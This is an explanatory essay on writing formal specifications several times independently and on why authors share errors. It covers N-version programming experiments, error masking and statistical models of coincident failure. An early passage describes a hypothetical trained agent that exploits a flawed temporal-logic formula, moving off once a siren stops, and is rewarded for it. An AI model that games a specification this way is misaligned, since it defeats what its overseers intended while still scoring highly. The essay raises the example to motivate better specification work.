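# Writing a formal specification several times independently: what cross-checking catches and what correlated errors hide

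## The proposal and the background it needs

A formal specification states what a system must do, in a language exact enough for a machine to check the system's behaviour against it. Engineers write formal specifications for railway signalling and for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, and AI researchers use them to set goals and limits for trained agents. Writing one is hard, and mistakes in it tend to persist through all later work. One way to catch them is a cross-check, in which several authors write the specification separately from the same source, and someone then compares the results and investigates every disagreement. The idea grew out of N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s in which separate teams write the same program several times. A cross-check works only to the extent that the authors avoid making the same mistakes, which is hard to do.

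### Requirements, formal specifications and authoring errors

A requirement is what people want of a system, usually stated in ordinary language. For example, a robot that works near people might have the requirement "Once the alarm sounds, the robot stays still until a person resets it." To turn this into a formal specification, an author has to choose facts that a machine can observe (the alarm is sounding, the robot is moving, a person is pressing the reset button) and define exactly how they must relate over time. A trace is one possible run of the robot, described as a sequence of states that each determine which facts are true at that moment. The specification classifies every possible trace as either allowed or forbidden, including those for which the original requirement is unclear.

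An authoring error is a difference between what a formal specification means and what its author or client meant. Suppose a client wants a robot to stop when an alarm sounds and stay still until someone has come to check, but the author's formula means "at every moment when the alarm is sounding, the robot is still". If the alarm stops after ten seconds, before anyone has come, the formula allows the robot to drive off.

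Later steps cannot repair this, however carefully they are done. An engineer can give a sound proof that the robot's controller satisfies the formula, even if the robot drives off the moment the siren stops. ERCIM News' *Experimenting with diversity in the formal development of railway signalling systems* notes that even model checking, in which a program searches the possible states of a model for a violation, cannot guarantee that the formal model captured the informal requirements. Training does not correct the error either. If an agent earns reward for deliveries and loses it for violating the formula, then moving off the moment the siren stops brings in more deliveries without a penalty. Training will therefore favour the behaviour that the client wanted to rule out, and the agent will score highly for it.

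Some of the standard vocabulary makes the problem harder to see. *On the Engineering of Crucial Software*, which came out of a NASA-funded project on software whose failure could endanger lives, defines failure as no longer complying with the requirements specification. By that definition, the robot that drives off has not failed if the faulty formula is the specification. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses "design" more broadly, counting errors in defining the specification as design faults, along with coding errors and compiler defects. This broader sense is more useful for studying authoring errors because it recognizes that the specification itself can be wrong.

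### Linear temporal logic

The robot requirement is about order in time, and such requirements are often written in a formal language called linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false at a given moment of a trace, and a trace satisfies a specification if the formula is true at the trace's first moment. LTL has the ordinary connectives (and, or, not, implies) and a few operators about time. In the table, *p* and *q* stand for any facts or formulas.

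| Operator | True at a moment if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G *p* (always) | *p* holds now and at every later moment | G (not collision): the robot never collides with anything |
| F *p* (eventually) | *p* holds now or at some later moment | F docked: the robot reaches its dock sooner or later |
| X *p* (next) | *p* holds at the very next moment | X lightOn: the light is on one step from now |
| *p* U *q* (until) | *q* holds now or at some later moment, and *p* holds at every moment before that one | charging U full: the battery charges until it is full, and it does become full |
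| *p* W *q* (weak until) | either *p* U *q* is true, or *p* holds now and for ever | gateShut W unlocked: the gate stays shut unless someone unlocks it, which may never happen |

Operators can be nested, so G (ordered implies F delivered) means that every order has a delivery at the same moment or later. The two kinds of "until" differ only in whether *q* has to happen, so *p* U *q* is equivalent to *p* W *q* together with F *q*. English does not mark this difference, but an author writing in LTL has to choose between them. Someone who asks for the robot to stay still "until a person resets it" may or may not be requiring that a person eventually does so, and has probably never thought about it.

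### N-version programming and its two uses

Checking work by having it done twice is older than software. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who recommended giving the same calculation to separate "computers" (people, at the time) and thought the check would be even stronger if they used different methods. Charles Babbage, whose calculating engine Lardner was writing about, proposed in 1837 to arrange a complicated formula in two or more distinct ways, with a set of cards for each. He wrote that if the results agreed, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all," but he supported this strong claim only with intuition.

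Hardware engineers later built computers with several identical channels, so that when one broke the others carried on. This helps against physical breakdown but not against software bugs, because every copy of a program contains the same ones. In 1975, Algirdas Avizienis at the University of California, Los Angeles, began working on a method in which separate people write each version of a program from the same specification. He first called it redundant programming. By the time he and Liming Chen published their work in 1977 and 1978, it had become N-version programming, where N is the number of versions and is at least two. The technique rested on what they called a fundamental conjecture, that identical faults in two or more versions will be much rarer if the programming efforts are independent.

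The best-known use of the versions is at run time, when all of them receive the same input and a voter passes on the majority's output. With only two versions, a disagreement leaves no majority, but it can still trigger a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps. A difference above a set threshold disconnected the system after a delay, leaving backup procedures for a safe landing. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals and points, and a disagreement turned the signals red.

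The second use is back-to-back testing, which takes place before anyone relies on the system. Engineers run the versions on a large number of inputs and investigate each disagreement. The main advantage is that they don't have to work out the right answers in advance, which can be slow and expensive for real-time software. Knight and Leveson point out that this method depends on the same conjecture as voting, because testers take an output to be correct whenever the versions agree.

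A cross-check of specifications belongs with this second use, and the difference from voting is bigger than it looks. Suppose two of three versions share a fault. A voter will side with the faulty pair and overrule the one version that is right. Under comparison the lone dissenter is enough to start an investigation, and the investigators can find out that the majority was wrong. So voting can go wrong as soon as a majority shares an error, while comparison misses an error outright only when every version shares it. (The investigators can still reach the wrong verdict, of course.)

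There is some evidence that investigating every discrepancy finds more faults than relying on a majority vote. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a simple reactor protection system. In a later re-run, any discrepancy led to an analysis of all three programs, and back-to-back testing found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Two other studies, which counted a fault as found only when a majority vote identified it, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure may explain part of the gap. It can hardly explain all of it, because the programs were different and the re-run team also tested again after removing faults, which exposes faults that earlier ones had hidden. The figures illustrate what comparison can gain over voting, but they are a poor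 measure of how much.

Comparison also creates extra work because it turns up harmless differences. Two correct programs can round a number differently, and somebody then has to decide whether the discrepancy is a fault.

### Moving the comparison up to the specification

In the usual form of N-version programming, all the teams work from one specification. If it is wrong, they can all implement it faithfully and produce programs that agree on every input but share the same error. Gaps and ambiguities in the specification also push the teams towards similar mistakes. Bishop found that a significant share of the faults in the early experiments were similar between versions, and that the specification was the major cause. Specification faults are also more likely to survive testing. In an experiment with reactor shutdown software at the German research centre KFK, 12 of 104 faults came from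 the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the coding and design faults, but 10 of the 18 faults that remained came from the specification.

The natural response is to write the specification more than once as well. Ramamoorthy, Mok and colleagues did this at the University of California for a pilot version of nuclear protection software, as described in *Application of a Methodology for the Development and Validation of Reliable Process Control Software* (1981). They had two specifications written independently in a formal specification language and compared them by symbolic execution, which runs a description on symbols instead of particular numbers so that a single run covers a whole class of inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, this comparison exposed faults in the specifications, which the team repaired before writing separate programs.

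Who writes the specifications matters as much as how many there are. Knight and Leveson contrast this work with an experiment by John Kelly and Avizienis, which used three specifications in three languages. One person had written all three, so in Knight and Leveson's view the independence was "syntactic only". Someone who has misunderstood the requirement is likely to repeat the mistake in each language. Using three notations can still expose notational slips, but it does little to catch a wrong idea of what the client wants.

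Nobody can tell from the 1981 project itself how much its comparison missed. Knight and Leveson note that the team assumed independence without testing it, and that when the two finished programs agreed on a test case, the team counted the output as correct without a separate check. An error common to both sides could have passed through every stage. The project does show that such a cross-check is feasible and finds real faults.

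Later writers disagreed about whether to do this routinely. Avizienis expected that writing two specifications independently, in two formal languages, and testing them by comparison would make specifications more dependable than any then available. The ERCIM News article proposes two independent formal specifications for railway signalling, for much the same reason. Bishop thought the benefit of diverse specifications uncertain, and he worried that they might not be equivalent, in which case programs built on them would be solving different problems. This is a serious worry if each specification has its own program in a running system, but it mostly doesn't apply to a cross-check. The comparison is meant to find such differences, and the client ends up with one corrected specification.

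Bishop's other reservation, that relying too heavily on diversity could produce "high conformity to the wrong specification", is harder to answer. Diversity protects against faults introduced after the independent work begins. Writing the specification several times extends that protection to the specification itself, but all the authors still work from the same requirement in ordinary language. If the client asked for the wrong thing, they may all formalize it correctly.

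### The steps of a cross-check

Avizienis worked out detailed rules for running an N-version project, and most of them carry over from programs to specifications. In order, a cross-check goes like this:

1. **Fix the source text.** Every author starts from the same written requirement. Avizienis warns that ambiguities and omissions in the common document can steer otherwise separate efforts towards related faults, and that hints about how to solve the problem reduce the variety of the answers.
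2. **Choose the authors and separate them.** Avizienis forbids all direct communication between teams. A coordinating team takes their questions in writing, replies to one team or to all of them, and keeps the messages, so that if two versions later turn out to share a fault, someone can look for the route by which it spread.
3. **Write.** Each author produces a complete formal specification alone. The authors do need common names for the observable facts, since otherwise nobody can compare their formulas.
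4. **Compare.** The thing to look for is a distinguishing trace, a possible run of the system that one specification allows and another forbids. Reading the texts side by side is a poor substitute, because two formulas can look quite different and mean the same, or differ by a single letter and mean different things.
5. **Settle the disagreements.** Someone shows the distinguishing trace to the client and asks whether the system may behave like that. For the robot, the question might be "The siren has stopped and nobody has pressed reset. May it move?" The answer may convict one author or most of them, or it may reveal that the client had never decided.
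6. **Judge what the agreement shows.** After the repairs the specifications agree, and somebody has to say how much confidence that agreement deserves.

### Independent authors and independent errors

The word "independent" causes trouble in the last step because it has two meanings. In the everyday sense, authors are independent if they do not talk to each other or see each other's work. An organizer can arrange that with rules and separate rooms. In the statistical sense, errors are independent if knowing that one author got a situation wrong does not change the probability that another did. The probability that both are wrong then equals the probability that the first is wrong multiplied by the probability that the second is. An organizer cannot guarantee this by imposing rules. Littlewood and colleagues criticize the "profligate" use of the word in this field in a footnote, noting that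 only the statistical sense has a formal definition.

They also describe the hope that connects the two senses, which is that people who work differently will write different versions, and that different versions will fail in different situations. Either step can fail, since two authors with different training may write the same formula, and two formulas that look nothing alike may still go wrong on the same trace. Ideally, the situations one author tends to get wrong are those another handles especially well, and the pair then does better than independence would predict.

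Suppose two authors who have never met both read "once the alarm sounds" as "whenever the alarm is sounding", and each writes the faulty formula for the robot. The comparison finds no trace that distinguishes their formulas, so nobody asks the client anything, and the error goes into use with both authors' approval. Complete isolation did not help, because the error came from the English sentence and an ordinary way of reading it.

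Knight and Leveson suspected that this is common. They thought that people solving a hard intellectual problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work apart, for instance in handling boundary conditions, and that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. When they asked their own programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. They then tested 27 separately written programs on a million inputs, and the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

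## How often independently written programs fail together

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment, published in 1986, to test whether the failures of separately written programs are statistically independent. Some earlier projects, including Ramamoorthy's, had assumed they were. Others had found shared faults, but their designs did not allow a statistical conclusion.

### The 1986 experiment

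The task came from an aerospace company. A program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checks them against fifteen conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition, for example, is that a set of the points fits inside a circle of a given radius. An earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had used the same problem and run into unexpected ambiguities, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification with those in mind. (Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes a recent replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, with language models writing the programs.)

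Students in senior and graduate classes wrote the 27 programs in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, but could consult any reference books. The organizers answered questions by email, and wrote to everyone if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification. Each student received fifteen sets of inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Each program had a different set of tests, because a common set could have removed the same shared faults from all of them.

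Knight and Leveson generated the million test inputs at random and compared the programs' outputs with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already passed several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a run counted as a failure if any result was wrong or the program crashed.

The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs.

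Knight and Leveson measured how surprising this was with a statistic called *z*. If *K* is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, and *m* is the number that independence predicts, then

*z* = (*K* − *m*) / √*m*

(The exact formula has one more factor under the root, but here it is almost exactly 1.) They reported *z* = 100.51, when any value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level. The paper does not print *m*, but with *K* = 1,255 the formula gives about 126, since (1,255 − 126) / √126 is roughly 100.6. Calculating *m* from the failure counts of the individual programs gives 127. So there were about ten times as many joint failures as independence predicts.

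The excess is much larger for bigger groups of programs. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, but fewer than one such input would be expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

For a check with two authors, the most relevant figure is how often pairs of programs fail together. The published counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 of the million inputs. Independence predicts about 0.36, so multiplying the two failure rates underestimates joint failures here by a factor of about 36. But an average program failed on 702 inputs, and when one program was wrong, a second one picked at random was right about 98 percent of the time. Comparing two programs would therefore still have exposed nearly all the failures.

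Some pairs were much worse than this average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them.

### The mistakes behind the joint failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. They described two of these shared faults in detail.

The first mistake, made in four of the 27 programs, was to compare the cosines of angles, when the task requires a program to compute and compare the angles themselves. With unlimited precision this makes no difference, but the students had to use a comparison function with limited precision. Near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes (the cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by less than 0.0002), so two different angles can appear equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs.

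The second was a missing case. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can take one of them as a vertex and compute the angle between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, where the vertex lies between the other two points.

Programs that shared a misconception did not always fail together. The cosine mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. With the straight-line mistake, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. Both programs missed the same case, but the omission interacted differently with the rest of each program.

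Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults. Earlier use had already exposed its weak points, and in their opinion none of these faults involved anything ambiguous, inconsistent or missing in the text. They attributed the cosine mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line mistake to a poor understanding of geometry. They were judging their own document, but their view is easy to believe for these two faults. No reasonable reading of "on a straight line" excludes the case where the vertex is in the middle.

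Shared faults were also not limited to one university or to inexperienced programmers. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program that shared several faults with other people's.

A later paper by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some programmers made equivalent logical errors, as one would expect if parts of the problem were harder than others. It also found that apparently different errors made programs fail together. They attributed this to some special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once.

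### The dispute

The result drew years of criticism, nearly all of it from Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics complained that classroom programmers had worked casually, without the discipline that N-version programming demands. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had used students too, and that paying them or having them work in the summer could hardly change which mistakes they made. They thought students' errors would, if anything, be more random than professionals'. They also pointed to a participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program's failures correlated with those of a program by a student with no professional experience. This is only one case, and the experiment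 doesn't show how a group of professionals would have done.

Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be adequate for such software. But the students had already tested their programs, and the acceptance test only served to keep unsuitable ones out of the experiment. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, against 0.27 in Kelly's experiment at UCLA (although Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose). Knight and Leveson also cited Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They thought this made sense because people who write test data are likely to make the same common errors as the programmers.

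The critics also called the task too small to be realistic, because its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages in UCLA's six-language experiment. Knight and Leveson said that both programs were tiny by industrial standards. The UCLA specification was long because it dictated algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. As for the realism of the testing, each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event happened every ten minutes, a million of them would represent about twenty years of use.

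The most important claim was that UCLA's later work had produced different results. Knight and Leveson's reply to it is convincing. The UCLA team had counted identical faults and had not measured how often the programs failed on the same input, so it had not tested independence. Knight and Leveson could not show that a stricter process would make no difference, and they said that nobody had run the controlled experiment needed to find out. They rejected independence only for this one problem, and said explicitly that N-version programming might still work, perhaps with more versions.

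### Error masking

Part of the dependence came from the logic of the task. Bishop and his colleague F. D. Pullen studied programs from the Project on Diverse Software and found that some pairs of faults with little or nothing in common caused joint failures far more often than would be expected if the failures were independent. An OR operation just before the output caused this effect.

Suppose an output is true whenever at least one of several conditions is true. If a program wrongly computes one condition as true, nobody will notice when another condition is true anyway. The error only becomes visible when all the others are false. Let the probability of that be P₀, and suppose that two programs make internal errors independently of each other, with probabilities *a* and *b*. Then:

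- the first program visibly fails with probability *a* × P₀;
- the second visibly fails with probability *b* × P₀;
- both visibly fail with probability *a* × *b* × P₀, because both programs have the same input, so both errors become visible at the same time.

Multiplying the two visible failure rates gives *a* × *b* × P₀², so the true rate of joint failure is larger by a factor of 1/P₀. If the other conditions are all false on one input in fifty, the programs will fail together fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though the programmers made their errors independently.

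The launch task has many OR operations, because many groups of points can satisfy a condition and one group is enough. Bishop estimated that masking could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred in this task, and called it "something of a 'worst case'". The tenfold excess overall and the 36-fold excess for an average pair both fall within that range. But masking probably does not explain everything. Versions 8 and 20 failed together about a thousand times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and programmers did make the same mistakes about angles and straight lines. The experiment is solid evidence that people make the same mistakes, but failures would probably be less dependent in a task with less OR logic.

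### Two later experiments

NASA sponsored a larger experiment on a task with little room for masking. The programs had to estimate acceleration from a set of sensors, after working out which were faulty. Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, analysed twenty versions that sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. Kelly and Knight, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, were both co-authors. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the group again rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

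Fairly few of the faults were shared. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, another account of the project, lists 61 distinct faults, of which under 12 percent showed any positive correlation. Seven were similar across versions, and some appeared in as many as 14 programs, but most of the seven were trivial and proper testing would have caught them. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. The same account estimates that comparing programs in pairs could have eliminated about 90 percent of the faults. Comparing them in groups of five could have detected four of the seven similar faults but might have missed the other three.

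The device has four faces, and the programs check a relation between the sensors for each of the six pairs of faces. In *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, Walker and Caglayan (1991) report that five of the twenty programs, from three universities, mishandled the case in which four of these checks fail. They write that, in general, the errors arose because the programmers assumed this would never happen. As with the straight-line mistake, the consequences varied, with one program failing for all fifteen possible combinations of four failed checks and another for only three.

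A few shared faults greatly reduced the benefit of voting. Bishop reports that three programs voting together failed, on average, only about four times less often than a single program, and describes this figure as a statistically unbiased estimate. Failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of 30 for the same programs, and neither work explains the difference. Bishop's average covers a wide range. Depending on the operating mode, between 60 and 80 percent of the possible groups of three masked every failure, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20 percent or less.

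The best results came from the critics' side, in Lyu and He's *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm* (1993). Fifteen teams of students wrote software for landing an aircraft automatically. The project reused a revised specification, followed strict rules for communication between the teams and the coordinator, and had far more extensive acceptance testing than earlier experiments. Bishop counts only two similar faults in the twelve versions he analyses, neither in more than two programs, and no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. The coordinators answered about 11 questions per team, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment.

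It is hard to say how much of this was due to the rules, because the specification and the testing had improved too. The programs also did not clearly fail more independently. After the first round of acceptance tests, the average triple failed about 13 times less often than a single program, compared with about 18 times less often for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. After the second round, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. A triple could then hardly fail, because at most one of its members was faulty. Bishop attributes the improvement largely to better programs with fewer common faults. This partly supports Avizienis and his colleagues, since a careful process does seem to reduce shared faults. But much of the gain came from fewer mistakes of any kind, and careful work on a single version would also bring some of that.

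### From programs to specifications

In each of these three experiments, all the teams worked from the same specification. Nobody measured what happens when people write the specification, so applying the results to a cross-check means extrapolating from people who write programs to people who write specifications.

Some of these mistakes would carry over to specifications. An author who forgets the 180-degree case while programming can just as easily forget it while writing a formula that defines "on a straight line". Walker and Caglayan distinguish a conceptual error, a misconception about how the program is meant to behave, from the logical error it causes in the code. A specification author who misunderstands the client makes a conceptual error. The cosine mistake is different because it depended on limited-precision arithmetic, and a formula about when a robot may move uses little or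 none.

Specification authors are probably worse off than the programmers were in two respects. First, Knight and Leveson's students worked from a document that had already been refined through earlier use, while the authors in a cross-check usually start from ordinary language that nobody has tried to formalize. The NASA experiment suggests that ambiguities will then cause some of the most persistent shared errors. Second, a specification either allows a trace or forbids it, so two authors who are both wrong about a trace always agree about it. Two programs that compute a number, by contrast, can both be wrong and still disagree, which alerts the testers. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, point out that when only two outputs are possible, every failure produces the same wrong answer, whether or not the underlying faults are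 similar.

The tenfold excess and the 98 percent do not carry over to formal specifications, because both describe random inputs to one task, weighted by how often each kind of input came up. When comparing two formulas, one can instead search for a trace that satisfies one but not the other, however rare it is. This would help with a fault like the straight-line one, where the same mistake had different effects in different programs.

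Specifications would also contain a different mix of errors from programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and testing may remove mostly the faults unique to one program, so that shared faults make up a growing proportion of what is left. Specification authors have no set of correct answers to debug against, so their first drafts probably contain many individual slips as well as shared misconceptions. A cross-check should be good at finding the slips, so a long list of disagreements is poor evidence that it has also found the shared errors.

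Knight and Leveson could tell when two programs failed on the same input only because their gold program gave them a trusted answer for each of the million inputs. They acknowledged that they would still have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, including the gold one. Measuring shared errors in specifications the same way would require a trusted verdict on every trace in the test, including strange ones the client has never thought about.

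## Calculating what agreement between authors is worth

Without trusted verdicts, we can't count the errors that separate authors share, but we can calculate how often they would share one under stated assumptions, and how much their agreement is then worth. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the standard model for this a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. Eckhardt and Lee designed it for programs, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes mistakes shared by different people doing any one task.

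### Why separate authors share errors

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two similar coins in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², which is 0.26. Neither coin influences the other, but they match slightly more often than independence predicts because they always face the same condition.

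Authors who formalize the same requirement also face the same conditions. For each situation *x*, the difficulty function θ(*x*) is the probability that a randomly chosen author gets *x* wrong. In a specification, each situation is a trace, and an author gets it wrong by allowing a trace the client would forbid or forbidding one the client would allow. If the client would forbid the robot from driving off when the siren stops, but three in ten possible authors would allow it, that trace has θ = 0.3.

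Let E[…] stand for an average over all situations, with each one weighted by how likely it is to come up. Then:

- One author is wrong about a random situation with probability E[θ].
- Two authors who work separately are both wrong about a particular situation *x* with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)².
- They are both wrong about a random situation with probability E[θ²].

The variance of θ, written Var(θ), is the average squared distance of θ from its mean, which works out as E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives the model's main result:

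E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the figure that independence predicts. The second term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all situations are equally difficult. So if difficulty varies at all, authors will share errors more often than independence predicts, even though they never spoke and, for any given situation, one author's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

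Error masking is a special case of this. Difficulty is zero on every input where another condition hides the error, and that variation alone produces the factor of 1/P₀.

Programs that rarely fail can still fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the excess depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with an invented population of programs that fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, with no input causing more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but takes seventeen under their model.

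### A thousand situations

Suppose a requirement covers 1,000 equally likely situations. In 990 of them θ is 0.001, so hardly anyone gets them wrong. In the other 10 θ is 0.5, perhaps because the source text has two natural readings there. Then:

E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

One author gets about six of the thousand situations wrong. If their errors were independent, two authors would both get a given situation wrong with probability 0.00599², or about 0.000036, and would share about 0.036 errors across the thousand. They actually share 2.5 on average, about 70 times as many.

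If one author is wrong about a situation, the probability that a second is wrong too is 0.0025 / 0.00599, or 42 percent. It is this high because the first error is evidence that the situation is difficult, as Littlewood explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996). Here, 5 of an author's 5.99 expected errors fall in the ten hard situations. So when one author is wrong, the situation is a hard one 83 percent of the time, and in hard situations the second author is wrong half the time. The probability that a second and a third author are both wrong too is 21 percent.

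The same numbers give the value of a cross-check. The two authors disagree about roughly seven situations, five of them hard and two easy. If the client settles all seven correctly, only the 2.5 shared errors remain, and the error rate falls from about 0.6 percent for one author to 0.25 percent, a reduction of 58 percent. Someone who assumed the authors' errors were independent would have expected a reduction of more than 99 percent.

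These are averages, and a particular pair of authors can do much better or worse. Suppose a single misreading accounts for all ten hard situations, so each author either has it or doesn't. A quarter of the time both have it, and the comparison exposes none of the ten errors. Half the time only one has it, and a single distinguishing trace can lead to the repair of all ten. In the hard situations, a pair therefore shares either all ten errors or none, though the average is still 2.5.

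### Two wrong verdicts always match

So far the calculation has counted every shared error as one the comparison misses. This is right for specifications but often too pessimistic for programs.

Two wrong programs go unnoticed only if their outputs match. Suppose an input has ten possible wrong answers, all equally common among the programs that fail. Two failing programs then give the same wrong answer one time in ten, so the probability of an unnoticed error on that input is θ²/10, where θ is the probability that a program fails on it. In general, the probability of an unnoticed error is θ² multiplied by the probability that two wrong answers match. Misconceptions tend to make some wrong answers much more common than others, so in practice wrong answers will match more often than an even spread suggests.

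If two authors are both wrong about a situation in a specification, the probability that they agree is 1, because the only possible verdicts are "allowed" and "forbidden" and just one of those is wrong. Comparing their verdicts on the thousand situations therefore misses all of the shared errors, 2.5 on average. It would miss only 0.25 on average if the situations were inputs to programs with ten equally common wrong answers.

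Eckhardt and Lee counted joint failures as system failures whether the wrong outputs matched or differed, because they assumed that in critical functions such as flight control, noticing a disagreement would not be enough to save the system. A cross-check happens before use, so only matching errors matter. Results about programs with many possible outputs can therefore make comparison look better than it will be for specifications.

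Comparing two specifications can still reveal a misconception their authors share, but only if the formulas disagree on some trace. Suppose a robot should stay still after an alarm until it is reset, and neither author realises this. One requires the robot to be still whenever the alarm is sounding, and the other also requires it to be still for one step afterwards. Both wrongly allow the robot to drive off at the second silent step, so comparing their verdicts on that trace does not expose the error. But if the robot drives off at the first silent step, the first formula allows it and the second forbids it. When the client sees that trace and answers that the robot must wait for a reset, the answer shows that both formulas are wrong.

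### Adding more authors

With *N* authors, a comparison misses an error only if all *N* are wrong, which happens with probability E[θ^*N*]. In the example, each extra author roughly halves the number of missed errors, because the hard situations have θ = 0.5. Extra authors help much less in harder situations. If nine in ten authors would get a situation wrong, five authors will all get it wrong 59 percent of the time.

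A situation that every author would get wrong has θ = 1, and 1^*N* is 1 however large *N* is. The table shows how many of the 1,000 situations every author gets wrong, on average. In the last column, one of the easy situations is replaced by one with θ = 1.

| Authors | If errors were independent | Ten hard situations | Ten hard situations and one with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6.99 |
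| 2 | 0.036 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | below 0.0001 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 10 | below 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Ten authors nearly eliminate the errors in the hard situations, but the last error remains. Littlewood illustrates the extreme case with emergency cooling pumps. If one environment in ten makes every pump of a certain type fail, and no pump fails in the other environments, then two pumps both fail exactly as often as one pump does. The equivalent for a specification is a source text that states the wrong requirement so clearly that every competent author formalizes it.

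Voting is more fragile than comparison here. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 60 percent of programs fail on certain inputs, and a majority vote on those inputs becomes less reliable as programs are added. Comparison becomes more reliable, because the probability that every program is wrong on such an input falls from 0.6 with one program to about 0.006 with ten.

### Authors from two different processes

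The model assumes that all the authors come from one population, with one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that people develop by different methods. Say that authors using process A have difficulty function θA, and authors using process B have θB. For a particular situation, one author of each kind will both be wrong with probability θA(*x*) × θB(*x*). Averaging over situations gives

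E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the situations that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, which a variance cannot be, the pair shares fewer errors than independence predicts. If A and B have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals that function's variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

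If B's ten hard situations in the earlier example of a thousand are all different from A's, both kinds of author still have a mean error of 0.00599, but a mixed pair shares only 0.011 errors per thousand situations, compared with 0.036 under independence and 2.5 for two authors of the same kind. If even one of the ten hard situations is the same for both, the mixed pair shares 0.26 errors, about seven times the independent figure. That is still about a tenth of what two similar authors would share, so mixing is well worth it in this example, but it beats independence only if the two processes have almost no difficulty in common.

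A mixed pair is a reasonable choice even without knowing the covariance. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, θA θB is at most the average of θA² and θB². A mixed pair therefore shares errors no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. This leads to the rule Littlewood gives for components, that someone with no reason to prefer A–A to B–B should choose A–B.

This rule does not apply if process B is known to be worse. Suppose B's authors get A's ten hard situations wrong 60 percent of the time and another twenty wrong 90 percent of the time. B's authors have weak points of their own, but a mixed pair still shares 3 errors on average, compared with 2.5 for two A authors. Littlewood and colleagues warn about this trade-off and note that the background knowledge needed to settle it is usually missing.

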